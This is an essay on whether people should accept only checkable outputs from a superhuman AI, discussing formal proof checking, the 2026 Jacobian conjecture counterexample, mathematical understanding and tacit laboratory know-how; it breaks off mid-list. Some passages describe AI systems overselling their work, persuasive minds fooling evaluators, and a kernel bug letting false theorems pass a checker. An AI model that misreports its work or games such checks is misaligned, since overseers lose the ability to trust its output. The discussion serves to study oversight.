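# Valuable knowledge that cannot be delivered in checkable form

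## What counts as a checkable output

A superhuman mind, meaning one that reasons better than any person across most fields, could give people knowledge they would not reach alone. People could test some of that knowledge themselves, but not all of it, even if all of it were true and useful. Suppose a government asks such a mind for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The government also asks whether to sign a treaty that would cap its stock of missiles for thirty years.

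A proof can be written in a formal language, in which every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A small program can check each line. The person running it doesn't need to judge whether the author is trustworthy, because the program rejects any proof with an invalid step, whether the author was hostile or just confused.

The treaty advice might be one word, "sign", followed by forty pages of reasons. Officials can look up the facts cited in those pages. But the recommendation also depends on what rival states will do over thirty years, with the treaty and without it, and on how much risk of war a country should accept. No test available this year can check those judgments, so a government that signs because of the advice is trusting the adviser.

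A checkable output comes with a test that people can run without trusting the output's producer, and whose result settles whether the output is correct. Looking up the memo's citations requires no trust in its author, but it is only a partial check, a test that can expose some errors in an output but cannot show that it is correct. Asking related questions to see whether the answers are consistent is another partial check. Asking a second copy of the same mind to review the memo still requires trust, since anyone who doubts the author has the same grounds to doubt the copy.

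The checkable-only rule is the proposal that humans accept only checkable outputs from a superhuman mind. Proofs are the standard example of such outputs. Short-range predictions usually come next, though they fit the definition a little loosely because nobody can test a forecast for Thursday on Wednesday. A cautious user can wait until Friday, when the outcome is known, or risk very little on the forecast before then.

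The rule exists because a test that does not depend on trust leaves less room for manipulation. When people judge an answer by how convincing it looks, a cleverer author can make it look more convincing. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi from a man called Bob. The detective believes it partly because Bob could hardly have made up so much detail without slipping up. A superintelligent Bob could have, so the same alibi from him would be much weaker evidence.

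The problem doesn't require ill will either. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that training an AI on human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Ryan Greenblatt reports a milder problem that is already visible in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He finds that AI systems oversell their work and pass over its problems, mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. AI systems are also now persuasive enough that a reader's sense of conviction is a poor safeguard against error.

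### Proofs from an untrusted source

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro give the strongest published version of this idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They start from the difference in difficulty between finding a proof and checking one. Because a proof is a string of symbols, the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, and finding a valid one can be enormously hard. Checking a proof only takes time proportional to its length. The checker for Metamath, a formal system that can express mainstream mathematics, is 300 lines of Python.

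No system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, so a valid proof is equally good whether its author is friendly or hostile. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use this to control what AI systems do. Humans, with AI help, would specify what a program must and must not do. An AI would then write the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and hardware would run the program only if the proof passed. The AI would not be allowed to write the proof-checker.

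They also give a reason to accept nothing less than proof. Gödel's completeness theorem states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, they argue, some way of violating it exists, and a capable adversary may find it. People might still believe the system is safe, or have evidence that it is, but an adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence. In their view, mathematical proof is the only information that deserves absolute trust.

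This argument is persuasive for machines with finitely many states and a complete formal description. Tegmark and Omohundro also hold that people can model social systems precisely enough to prove things about them. But the treaty can't be checked the way a proof can, because nobody has axioms for how foreign ministries behave. A proof that signing is best would be a proof about somebody's model of the world, and people would then dispute whether the model was any good.

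Where formal checking applies, though, it takes little time. According to Lean's *Checker "kiota"* page, an independently written checker for Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, takes about 37 minutes to check all of Lean's main mathematical library. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that AI systems given only a specification produced verified code 27 percent of the time in Lean and 82 percent in Dafny, a language built for verification. The failed attempts mattered less than they would have in a legal brief, because the checker rejected them.

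A user who checks an output without trusting its producer must still trust other things. In their guide to validating proofs, Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For both, they recommend that the user write out the theorem's statement in a trusted environment. A separate tool then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, replays it through Lean's kernel (the core program that checks proofs) and confirms that it proves the requested theorem. The user still relies on the logic, the kernel, the tool and the sandbox, and on having stated the theorem correctly. The guide treats whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means as separate questions.

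The kernel has failed at least once. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement as a theorem, including a false one, even under the recommended procedure (Lean, 2026). According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a repository about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, got past both the official kernel and a week-old version of the main independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. A superhuman adversary would look for such bugs. The defence is that the checker is small, public and fixed, so people can keep inspecting it and write rival versions.

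*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that people could have verified short proofs informally, and that when proofs are too long to inspect, people must trust the AI they set out to evaluate. But for a long proof, people trust the proof checker, which the AI did not write. The paper is more convincing when it observes that many important tasks cannot be formalised at all.

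### Why a check may be missing

Outputs that can't be fully checked don't form a single kind, just as things that aren't ravens don't (the comparison is from *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*). There are at least five different reasons a full check may not be possible.

1. There is no agreed standard of correctness. Two people can agree on every fact about farming and still disagree about whether eating meat is wrong.
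2. The answer arrives too late. A forecast of the world's population in 2150 will prove right or wrong after everyone who asked for it has died.
3. Nobody ever sees the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had a different choice been made. A country signs a treaty, thirty peaceful years follow, and perhaps they would have followed anyway.
4. The benefit is a change in the recipient and not a text. A student who wants to see why a theorem holds gains little from a certificate that it does.
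5. Judging the output takes the expertise that the recipient was looking for. Someone who knows no physics cannot referee a new paper in string theory.

A standard that nobody has spelled out is easy to mistake for a missing one. Bowkis and colleagues divide research tasks into crisp ones, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, and fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost everyone can recognise a photograph of a bus, though hardly anyone can define what makes it one. Checking is a problem for the tasks they call hard to supervise, where human judgement of the output is systematically flawed.

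Waiting can make a claim about the future checkable, but it can't supply a missing counterfactual. A forecast of the population in 2150 can be compared with the actual figure once it is known. Whether a treaty prevented a war will remain uncertain even in hindsight, because we can observe what happened with the treaty but not what would have happened without it. When a choice recurs many times, people can sometimes assign it at random and learn its average effect, but governments don't sign the same treaty often enough to do this.

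The difficulty with explanation has a different source, because every symbol of the text may be checkable. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) calls theorems, proofs and refutations the residue of mathematical work and says that its product is human understanding. Understanding here means grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it and to handle new cases. A teacher can examine a student for that, but the examination tests the student rather than the proof, and running the proof through a checker again adds nothing to the student's understanding.

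Whether an output is checkable depends partly on the expertise of the person checking it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, notes that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. But the layperson cannot see whether the next team will be able to modify the code, and may not know to ask. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new string theory, even with the job split into small pieces and AIs debating the relevant points in front of them. Human string theorists might have the same trouble with superhuman string theory. There may be no other expert to consult about a superhuman expert's work, as there usually is for a human's.

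### Unwritten, untested and merely expensive

Some knowledge is hard to write down but can still be checked. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), in a list of what makes test questions hard for AI, has separate entries for knowledge that nobody can fully put into rules and for questions whose right answer is in dispute. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is tacit knowledge, which people use in doing something but have not put into words, or cannot. Anyone can check it by watching whether the rider stays up. Advice such as "Sign the treaty" is easy to write down, but nobody can check whether it is right.

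Tegmark grants that people can turn only a modest fraction of what they know into code, but he conjectures that for neural networks this fraction will grow with intelligence. If he is right, a superhuman mind could deliver more of what it knows as verified software. This would not help with knowledge that is hard to deliver in checkable form for reasons other than being hard to express.

An output can be checkable even if checking it is slow and expensive. Wei's example is "Eat only bison and broccoli", a claim that takes seconds to make and years to test on a general population. Somebody with enough money and patience could still run that test. Preparation can also make some checks easier. Once a programmer has written good test cases, checking the next hundred solutions takes almost no effort. But nobody can observe what would have happened if a country had refused the treaty, however much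 they spend.

A check that nobody can afford is useless in practice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of checking as rising with the delay before feedback, which makes corporate strategy and macroeconomic policy prohibitively expensive to audit. It warns that such work is easy to fake, because people under pressure accept a short-term proxy in place of the long-term result. A ten-year delay can therefore make checking merely expensive for a historian but impossible for a minister who has to decide within days.

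### Conceptual research and an objection

Carlsmith's essay is about whether AI can safely take over research on making AI safe, but its classification of research by how people evaluate it applies more widely. In some fields, people judge work by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments and on formal methods such as mathematics. In conceptual research, neither helps much, so people must evaluate the work by thinking and arguing about it. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. He thinks humanity has a weak record of evaluating such work, and points to how long disagreements in these fields last.

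Under this definition, whether work counts as conceptual research depends on the tools available to evaluate it, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Futurism does count because, although its questions have factual answers, nobody knows them when the work has to be evaluated. A question can also change category. Carlsmith notes that some theoretical ideas about deceptive AI became testable by experiment as AI systems improved.

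In the discussion of the essay, one reader objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual judgement. The reader had looked up how long neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed after release, and had found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. The reader argued that one team was probably not measuring what it thought it was measuring, and that repeating the measurement would never reveal this. A researcher who trusted only tests would repeat both experiments, get both numbers again, and conclude that biology is messy.

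Carlsmith replied that his definition still holds because, although having the idea takes conceptual thinking, experiments can probe it once somebody has proposed it. The reader was not satisfied. A person can usually confirm an omission that an AI reports in an analysis, but no comparable test exists for a report that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith is right about his definition, but the objection is still a problem for the checkable-only rule. Experiments alone rarely settle a question, because somebody has to judge what they measured. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Physicists corrected the error through repeated attempts over decades, and researchers in fields whose hypotheses are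 harder to test have been less successful at correcting theirs. A strict reading of the rule would therefore exclude much laboratory science as well as the philosophy. A looser reading would admit the science, but only by allowing the human judgement that the rule was meant to avoid.

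## Explanations: the Jacobian counterexample

Proofs are the standard example of checkable output, so the checkable-only rule should do less harm in mathematics than anywhere else. But a proof usually also explains its result. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, lists both roles among the values of the subject: proofs confer the highest degree of certainty, and they impart understanding of why their conclusions are true. In July 2026 an AI system helped to produce a result that anyone could check by hand but nobody could at first explain.

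### The conjecture and the map

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using a polynomial to compute each entry. One example sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²), undoes it. The one-variable map that sends x to x² has no inverse, because 3 and −3 both go to 9.

A polynomial map is almost linear near any given point, and its Jacobian determinant, a number computed from the map's partial derivatives, is the factor by which the map scales small volumes there. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed as a question in 1939, is that a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Such a map is reversible near every point, and the conjecture implies that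 it is also reversible as a whole.

With one variable this is easy, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative has the form ax + b. With two variables the question is still open, although T. T. Moh verified the conjecture for two-variable maps of degree up to 100. With three variables the conjecture is false. On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on X, which he had found with Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released the month before. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked a friend for suggesting the problem and Fable for working on it during the World Cup final. His map F sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

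- F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, the map needs a constant nonzero determinant and two inputs with the same output. It has three such inputs: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first point, x and y are zero, so the output is (z, 0, 0). For the second, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

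- F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point differs from the second only in the signs of x and y. That change leaves F₁ the same and reverses the signs of F₂ and F₃, which has no effect because both are zero.

The determinant takes longer by brute force, but Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, splits the map into simple steps that make it manageable. Write u = 1 + xy, v = 2 − 3xy − x²z and w = uv. Multiplying out then confirms three identities:

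- F₃ = vx
- F₂F₃ = 4w − 3w² + 2v
- F₁F₃² = w² − w³ + vw

We can compute the determinant of the map from (x, y, z) to the triple (F₁F₃², F₂F₃, F₃) in two ways, because determinants of successive maps multiply. Applying F first gives the determinant of F times F₃³. Using the new variables instead, the step from (x, y, z) to (x, u, v) contributes −x³, the step to (x, w, v) contributes v, and the last step contributes v[2(2w − 3w² + v) − w(4 − 6w)], or 2v². The product is −2x³v³, which equals −2F₃³. Equating the two results shows that the determinant of F is −2 wherever F₃ is not zero, and since the determinant is a polynomial, it is −2 everywhere.

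Readers don't have to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or the model to accept this. Those who would rather not depend on their own algebra can rely on *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated 20 July that checks the whole argument in the proof assistant Isabelle. It also confirms that copying extra variables through unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

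### Why it looked like a miracle

The mathematician Terence Tao wrote up the result two days after the announcement, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. He found the check extremely quick and the map, as presented, "like a massive miracle". His reason was a count. The determinant of a map built from three polynomials of degree 7 could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and for the determinant to be constant, all but one of them must vanish. That makes 1,329 conditions. Three polynomials of degree 7 have only 360 coefficients between them with which to meet those conditions. (Tao's post gives 1,299 conditions, an arithmetical slip, and 120 coefficients, which is the number for one polynomial.)

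The count slightly overstates how far the conditions outnumber the coefficients, because the map's components actually have degrees 7, 6 and 4. Those degrees give 679 conditions on 239 coefficients, which is still almost three per coefficient. Someone choosing coefficients without a plan would have almost no hope of finding such a map, so a reader who has checked every line still has good reason to think that something is missing.

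### Where the three points come from

Tao's explanation, which draws on geometric accounts that others had posted, starts with multiplying a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic polynomial Q = cs² + dst + et². This operation has no obvious connection to the conjecture. The product is a cubic, so multiplication maps the five coefficients a, b, c, d, e to the cubic's four coefficients, and the formulas for this map are polynomials.

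This map sends several inputs to the same output because a typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can serve as L, with the product of the other two as Q, so the same cubic arises in three ways.

The cubic also arises in infinitely many less interesting ways, because doubling L and halving Q leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes this freedom with the resultant, a²e − abd + b²c, which is zero exactly when L and Q share a root. Doubling L and halving Q doubles the resultant, so requiring it to equal 1 fixes the scale. The same requirement makes the map reversible near each point, because it keeps L's root different from both of Q's. A small change to the cubic moves its three roots only slightly, so one can still tell which belongs to L.

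So far there is a map that is reversible near every point and three-to-one overall. But it runs between four-dimensional spaces, and the space of inputs is not equivalent to ordinary four-dimensional space, as the conjecture requires. Tao therefore restricts attention to a three-dimensional slice of the cubics. Up to symmetry there are three kinds of slice, and just one kind works. Its simplest member is the set of cubics in which the coefficient of s²t is 1, which leaves two equations:

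- a²e − abd + b²c = 1
- ad + bc = 1

If a is not zero, the second equation gives d in terms of a, b and c, and the first then gives e. If a is zero, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c are both 1, while d and e can be anything. Each value of a therefore contributes one plane. Tao shows that the planes fit together smoothly, so three unrestricted numbers describe the whole set. Apart from a rescaling, these numbers are the x, y and z of Alpöge's map, and its outputs are the cubic's three other coefficients.

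This explains why the three points have the same output. Under Tao's formulas, the output (−1/4, 0, 0) corresponds to the cubic s²t − t³/4, which factors as t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). The point (0, 0, −1/4) corresponds to choosing t as the linear factor, (1, −3/2, 13/2) to choosing s − t/2, and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to choosing s + t/2, up to sign. *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) describes the inputs as cubics with one simple root marked, and the map as removing the mark.

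Tao could verify by calculation that the right kind of slice turns the inputs into ordinary three-dimensional space, but he wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this step. The following month van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, proved a general theorem about when removing certain surfaces from a larger space leaves ordinary space. In this case, ordinary space remains exactly when the plane that defines the slice touches the curve of cubics with a triple root, but not too closely. He gave the reason without choosing coordinates and showed why the other kinds of slice fail.

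Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, could not see how anyone would have found the map. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he starts from the fact that no component of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two nonconstant polynomials. Alpöge's third component is such a product, x times 2 − 3xy − x²z, so the map has no inverse. Van den Essen therefore looks for a map with a constant determinant and a component that factors, makes the simplest choice at each step, and solves for the remaining coefficients. He arrives at Alpöge's map, up to a rescaling of the variables. The mathematician David Speyer gave a third account, which Gao develops, using a curve that has three tangent lines through a typical point of the plane.

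These accounts are compatible. Tao's shows why the map is three-to-one, and van den Essen's shows how a person could have reached it. But because explanations can differ in this way, there is no single right answer to check one against. Some explanations also go less deep. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, use a symmetry and two further conditions to derive which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map, but they don't determine the coefficients. They also write, incorrectly, that the two-variable case is settled. A proof checker would not detect this error, because the remark plays no part in the proposition they prove.

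### What an explanation adds

Every step of Tao's account is ordinary mathematics that readers can check, so the checkable-only rule would allow each step if an AI had written it. AI did write some of it, or something close to it. Van Dobben de Bruyn reports that Andy Jiang, who posted the first geometric reading a day after the announcement, had also found it using AI. A proof checker can certify that the steps are valid, but not that they are the reason the map works or that anybody who reads them will see why.

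William Thurston, a Fields medallist, put this second aim first. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) he argued that the useful question about mathematicians is how they advance human understanding of mathematics. He discussed the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubt about the theorem. He also described how he had once proved theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, faster than he explained them, and other mathematicians then left the field. So a rapid series of results can discourage a community even when a human produces them.

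The philosopher Alison Hills has a more exact account, which she first developed for moral understanding. On her view, someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons for the conclusion, even in a similar case that nobody has explained to them. Someone who has merely heard the reason from a reliable source, and can repeat it, may be unable to do either in a new case.

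Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), takes understanding to be a grasp of how the pieces of a body of information fit together. He thinks a person can understand something without knowing it. Suppose someone, by luck, picks up an accurate history of how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains, and sees how the events led to one another. Kvanvig would say that this person understands the history but doesn't know it, because they could easily have been misinformed. He still requires the central claims to be true.

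If he is right, a superhuman mind that nobody has reason to trust could still give people understanding, as long as what it told them was true. But a reader who has grasped a well-connected falsehood may be in the same state of mind as one who has grasped the truth. Hills's account is more useful for testing understanding, because other people can observe abilities.

### The feeling of understanding

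People are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood 48 things, including zips, speedometers and flush toilets. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a pointed question about the mechanism. In later studies the overconfidence was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, for procedures and for the plots of films.

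These were small studies, mostly about household devices, and their figures may not hold for algebraic geometry. But they suggest a simple partial check. Before deciding that an AI's explanation has worked, the reader can close it and write it out from memory. This shows whether the reader has grasped the whole explanation or only followed each sentence, but not whether the explanation is true, because a reader can learn a false one thoroughly and reproduce it without a gap.

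### The Fields medallists' declaration

By September the argument about results without understanding had become public. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation mathematicians normally provide. Three days later Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself.

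The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. A famous problem used to be a good proxy because nobody could solve one without new ideas, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. If companies treat such problems as benchmarks, they can collect the solutions and skip this later work. The medallists fear that mass production of true-or-false verdicts will destroy fertile ground. They add that students acquire their skills by working on problems, and that AI-conceived ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them and pass them on. Tao gave a more practical reason a month earlier, in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Engineers and physicists don't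 dig through the latest research papers, so a result that never reaches a textbook is of little use to them.

More than 7,000 people signed within a week. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, didn't, and gave his reasons in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). He agrees that people learn from problems whether or not they solve them. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but discovered some facts about sequences of differences that later helped him understand polynomials. But he denies that understanding is every mathematician's primary goal. Some want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, others value solving problems as a means to understanding, and many fall somewhere between. He doesn't want a declaration to imply that problem-solvers, himself included, have the wrong temperament.

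Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He grants that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has kept changing, from geometric construction to computer-assisted proof. Because experts already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, he thinks building on computer-verified machine proofs adds to their tools. He also calls understanding partly a luxury, pointing out that finding longitude at sea once took great skill and nobody regrets that GPS made it easy.

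The comparison with GPS works well for results that people use as tools. An engineer who needs an error bound can apply a verified theorem, and would lose nothing under the checkable-only rule. The comparison is weaker for the Jacobian counterexample. People who know that the conjecture is false will stop trying to prove it, but they can do little else with that fact unless they know why it is false. Most of what mathematicians have since done with the result came from the explanations.

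The case also suggests that the rule may do less harm here than the medallists' alarm implies. Mathematicians went from three lines of algebra to a geometric account within a day and a general theorem by the end of August, so the missing explanation delayed understanding by only weeks. But the map is short and its ingredients are classical. Hundreds of pages of superhuman argument might be just as easy for a proof checker to verify and far harder for people to understand. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports Gowers's observation that almost all the most celebrated AI results up to August had been counterexamples, which makes the Jacobian case a doubtful guide to proofs.

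### Testing understanding with new problems

Hills's list suggests that we can partly check an explanation by giving the reader a problem it did not cover, rather than relying on how satisfied the reader feels. Researchers have applied this idea to chess concepts taught to grandmasters. It works particularly well in mathematics because the answers to the new problems can be checked.

Suppose a student has read Tao's account and an examiner asks how many inputs Alpöge's map sends to (0, 0, 0), and how many to (1/27, 2/3, 2). Someone who has only verified the counterexample must solve three polynomial equations for each output. The student can instead translate each output into a cubic. The first cubic is s²t. The linear factor L must not share a root with the quadratic factor, so L has to be t, not the repeated factor s, and there is exactly one input. The second cubic is (s + t/3)³, whose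 three factors are all the same, so there is no permissible L and no input. The same reasoning shows that no output comes from exactly two inputs. The examiner can confirm all of this with ordinary algebra, without trusting Tao, the student or any AI.

Mathematicians passed harder versions of the test. Gao extended the tangent-line account into a method that yields counterexamples in every dimension above two, some of which are not disguised copies of the three-dimensional ones. He credits himself with the main idea but discloses that Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and the writing. When someone who has received an explanation uses an AI to help solve a new problem, it is hard to tell how much of the understanding is their own. Van Dobben de Bruyn used no AI, which makes that case easier to interpret. A proper test would remove the AI and compare people who had read the explanation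 with similar people who had seen only the verified result.

New problems can also expose a false explanation. One attractive but false explanation is that the counterexample needs three dimensions because a cubic has three roots. If that were the whole reason, applying the same recipe to a quadratic, which has two roots, should give a counterexample in two dimensions and settle the open case. A student who tries this multiplies as + bt by cs + dt, sets the resultant ad − bc equal to 1, and looks for a suitable slice. Up to symmetry there are two candidates. Fixing the coefficient of s² gives ac = 1, which excludes a = 0 and leaves a gap that an ordinary plane doesn't have. Fixing the coefficient of st gives ad + bc = 1. Combined with ad − bc = 1, this forces bc = 0, so the set splits into two pieces. Neither slice is a plane, so the recipe fails for the quadratic, and the number of roots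 can't be the whole reason.

The explanation failed because the student happened to try a case where it gives the wrong answer. A false explanation will pass if it gives the right answer to every problem anyone sets. Students of Ptolemy's astronomy could predict fairly well where Mars would appear next year while believing that the sun and planets circled the earth. Those predictions were useful, but their success also made the students surer of the rest of the theory. A false explanation that passes can therefore do more damage than one that nobody has tested.

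An author who is cleverer than the examiners could exploit this by supplying an account that works in the cases they are likely to check. In mathematics, readers can also demand a proof of every step and reject the account at the first step that fails. An explanation of why a war broke out has no steps that can be proved in this way, and the answers are also disputed in the new cases on which a historian might test it.

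## Know-how: a laser that papers could not teach

Someone copying a new piece of laboratory equipment often has less to go on than a mathematician with a complete proof, because the equipment's builders may have left out of their written account things they didn't know they were doing. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how physicists learned to build one such device, a laser.

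### Copying the TEA laser

The device was the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power. The laser needs an electrical discharge that spreads evenly through the gas, but at high pressure the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by sending very short pulses across the gas, so that an arc had no time to form. It first ran the laser in 1968 but kept it a military secret until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

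In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later those of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Much had been published on the laser by the time he wrote, but nobody he had spoken to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded in copying it had been in contact with one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or people who moved between them. Even then the first attempt often failed, and the learners had to go back for more help. One British group outside the sample built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't find out why it failed, and gave up.

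Having the information was not enough to teach someone else to build the laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

Some of this was ordinary secrecy. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist told Collins that he always told the truth but not the whole truth. But the builders couldn't have revealed everything even if they had wanted to. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives the example of a large capacitor, a heavy component that stores charge. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but then the lead to the top electrode was too long and had too much inductance (opposition to a change in current) for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they could copy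 the frame without knowing why it mattered.

Builders could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought that sharing this would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

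### Twenty years of failed measurements

A later case took much longer. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature, while other laboratories had measured no more than about 50 million. If the Russians were right, sapphire was the best material known for the mirrors of the next gravitational-wave detectors.

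Collins's *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000) follows a Glasgow group that tried to repeat the measurement. The group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow, but the group still couldn't get a high Q. Chekhov left them a piece of sapphire, and over three weeks they tried twenty ways of hanging it without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. In June 1999 he returned with another piece, and after a week's work the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. One member later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

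Much of what they had learned was about grease. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and friction between the two drains its energy. The Russians had published advice to use a fatty film such as pork fat, but no one could put the right amount into words. Chekhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. This worked with only some people's skin, so the Glasgow group came to distinguish "Fred-grease" from "George-grease" in its notebooks. The group also learned patience. When several runs gave the same Q, they had been inclined to accept it, whereas Chekhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

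### What a patient writer could put into words

Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He worked out the rule that cyclists follow, though few of them know it. In modern notation, a rider leaning at an angle θ and travelling at speed v has to steer along a curve of radius v²/(g tan θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Memorising this formula does not teach someone to ride.

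The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his best-known argument, which is a regress. Suppose people could act intelligently only by first considering some truth about how to act. People can also consider a truth intelligently or stupidly. To do it intelligently, they would first have to consider another truth, and so on, so nobody could ever begin.

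According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, philosophers mostly took Ryle's distinction for granted until Stanley and Williamson published *Knowing How* (2001), which argues that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On this view, as Pavese puts it in *Skill in Epistemology II*, knowing how to do something is knowing a true answer to the question of how you could do it yourself. Stanley and Williamson answer Ryle's regress argument by saying that people can use a truth without first considering it, as when someone who knows that turning the knob will open the door just turns it.

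Stanley and Williamson hold, against Ryle, that know-how consists of truths. Even on their view, a good writer couldn't put all of it on paper, because the person must also grasp the truth in a practical way, and a non-swimmer doesn't get that from a swimming manual. So their dispute with Ryle makes little difference to how much know-how a superhuman mind could deliver as text.

Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) is more helpful here because it sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from writing it down.

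- **Relational** tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or not realise that the reader lacks it, or not have noticed it themselves.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge depends on the body, like a cyclist's balance.
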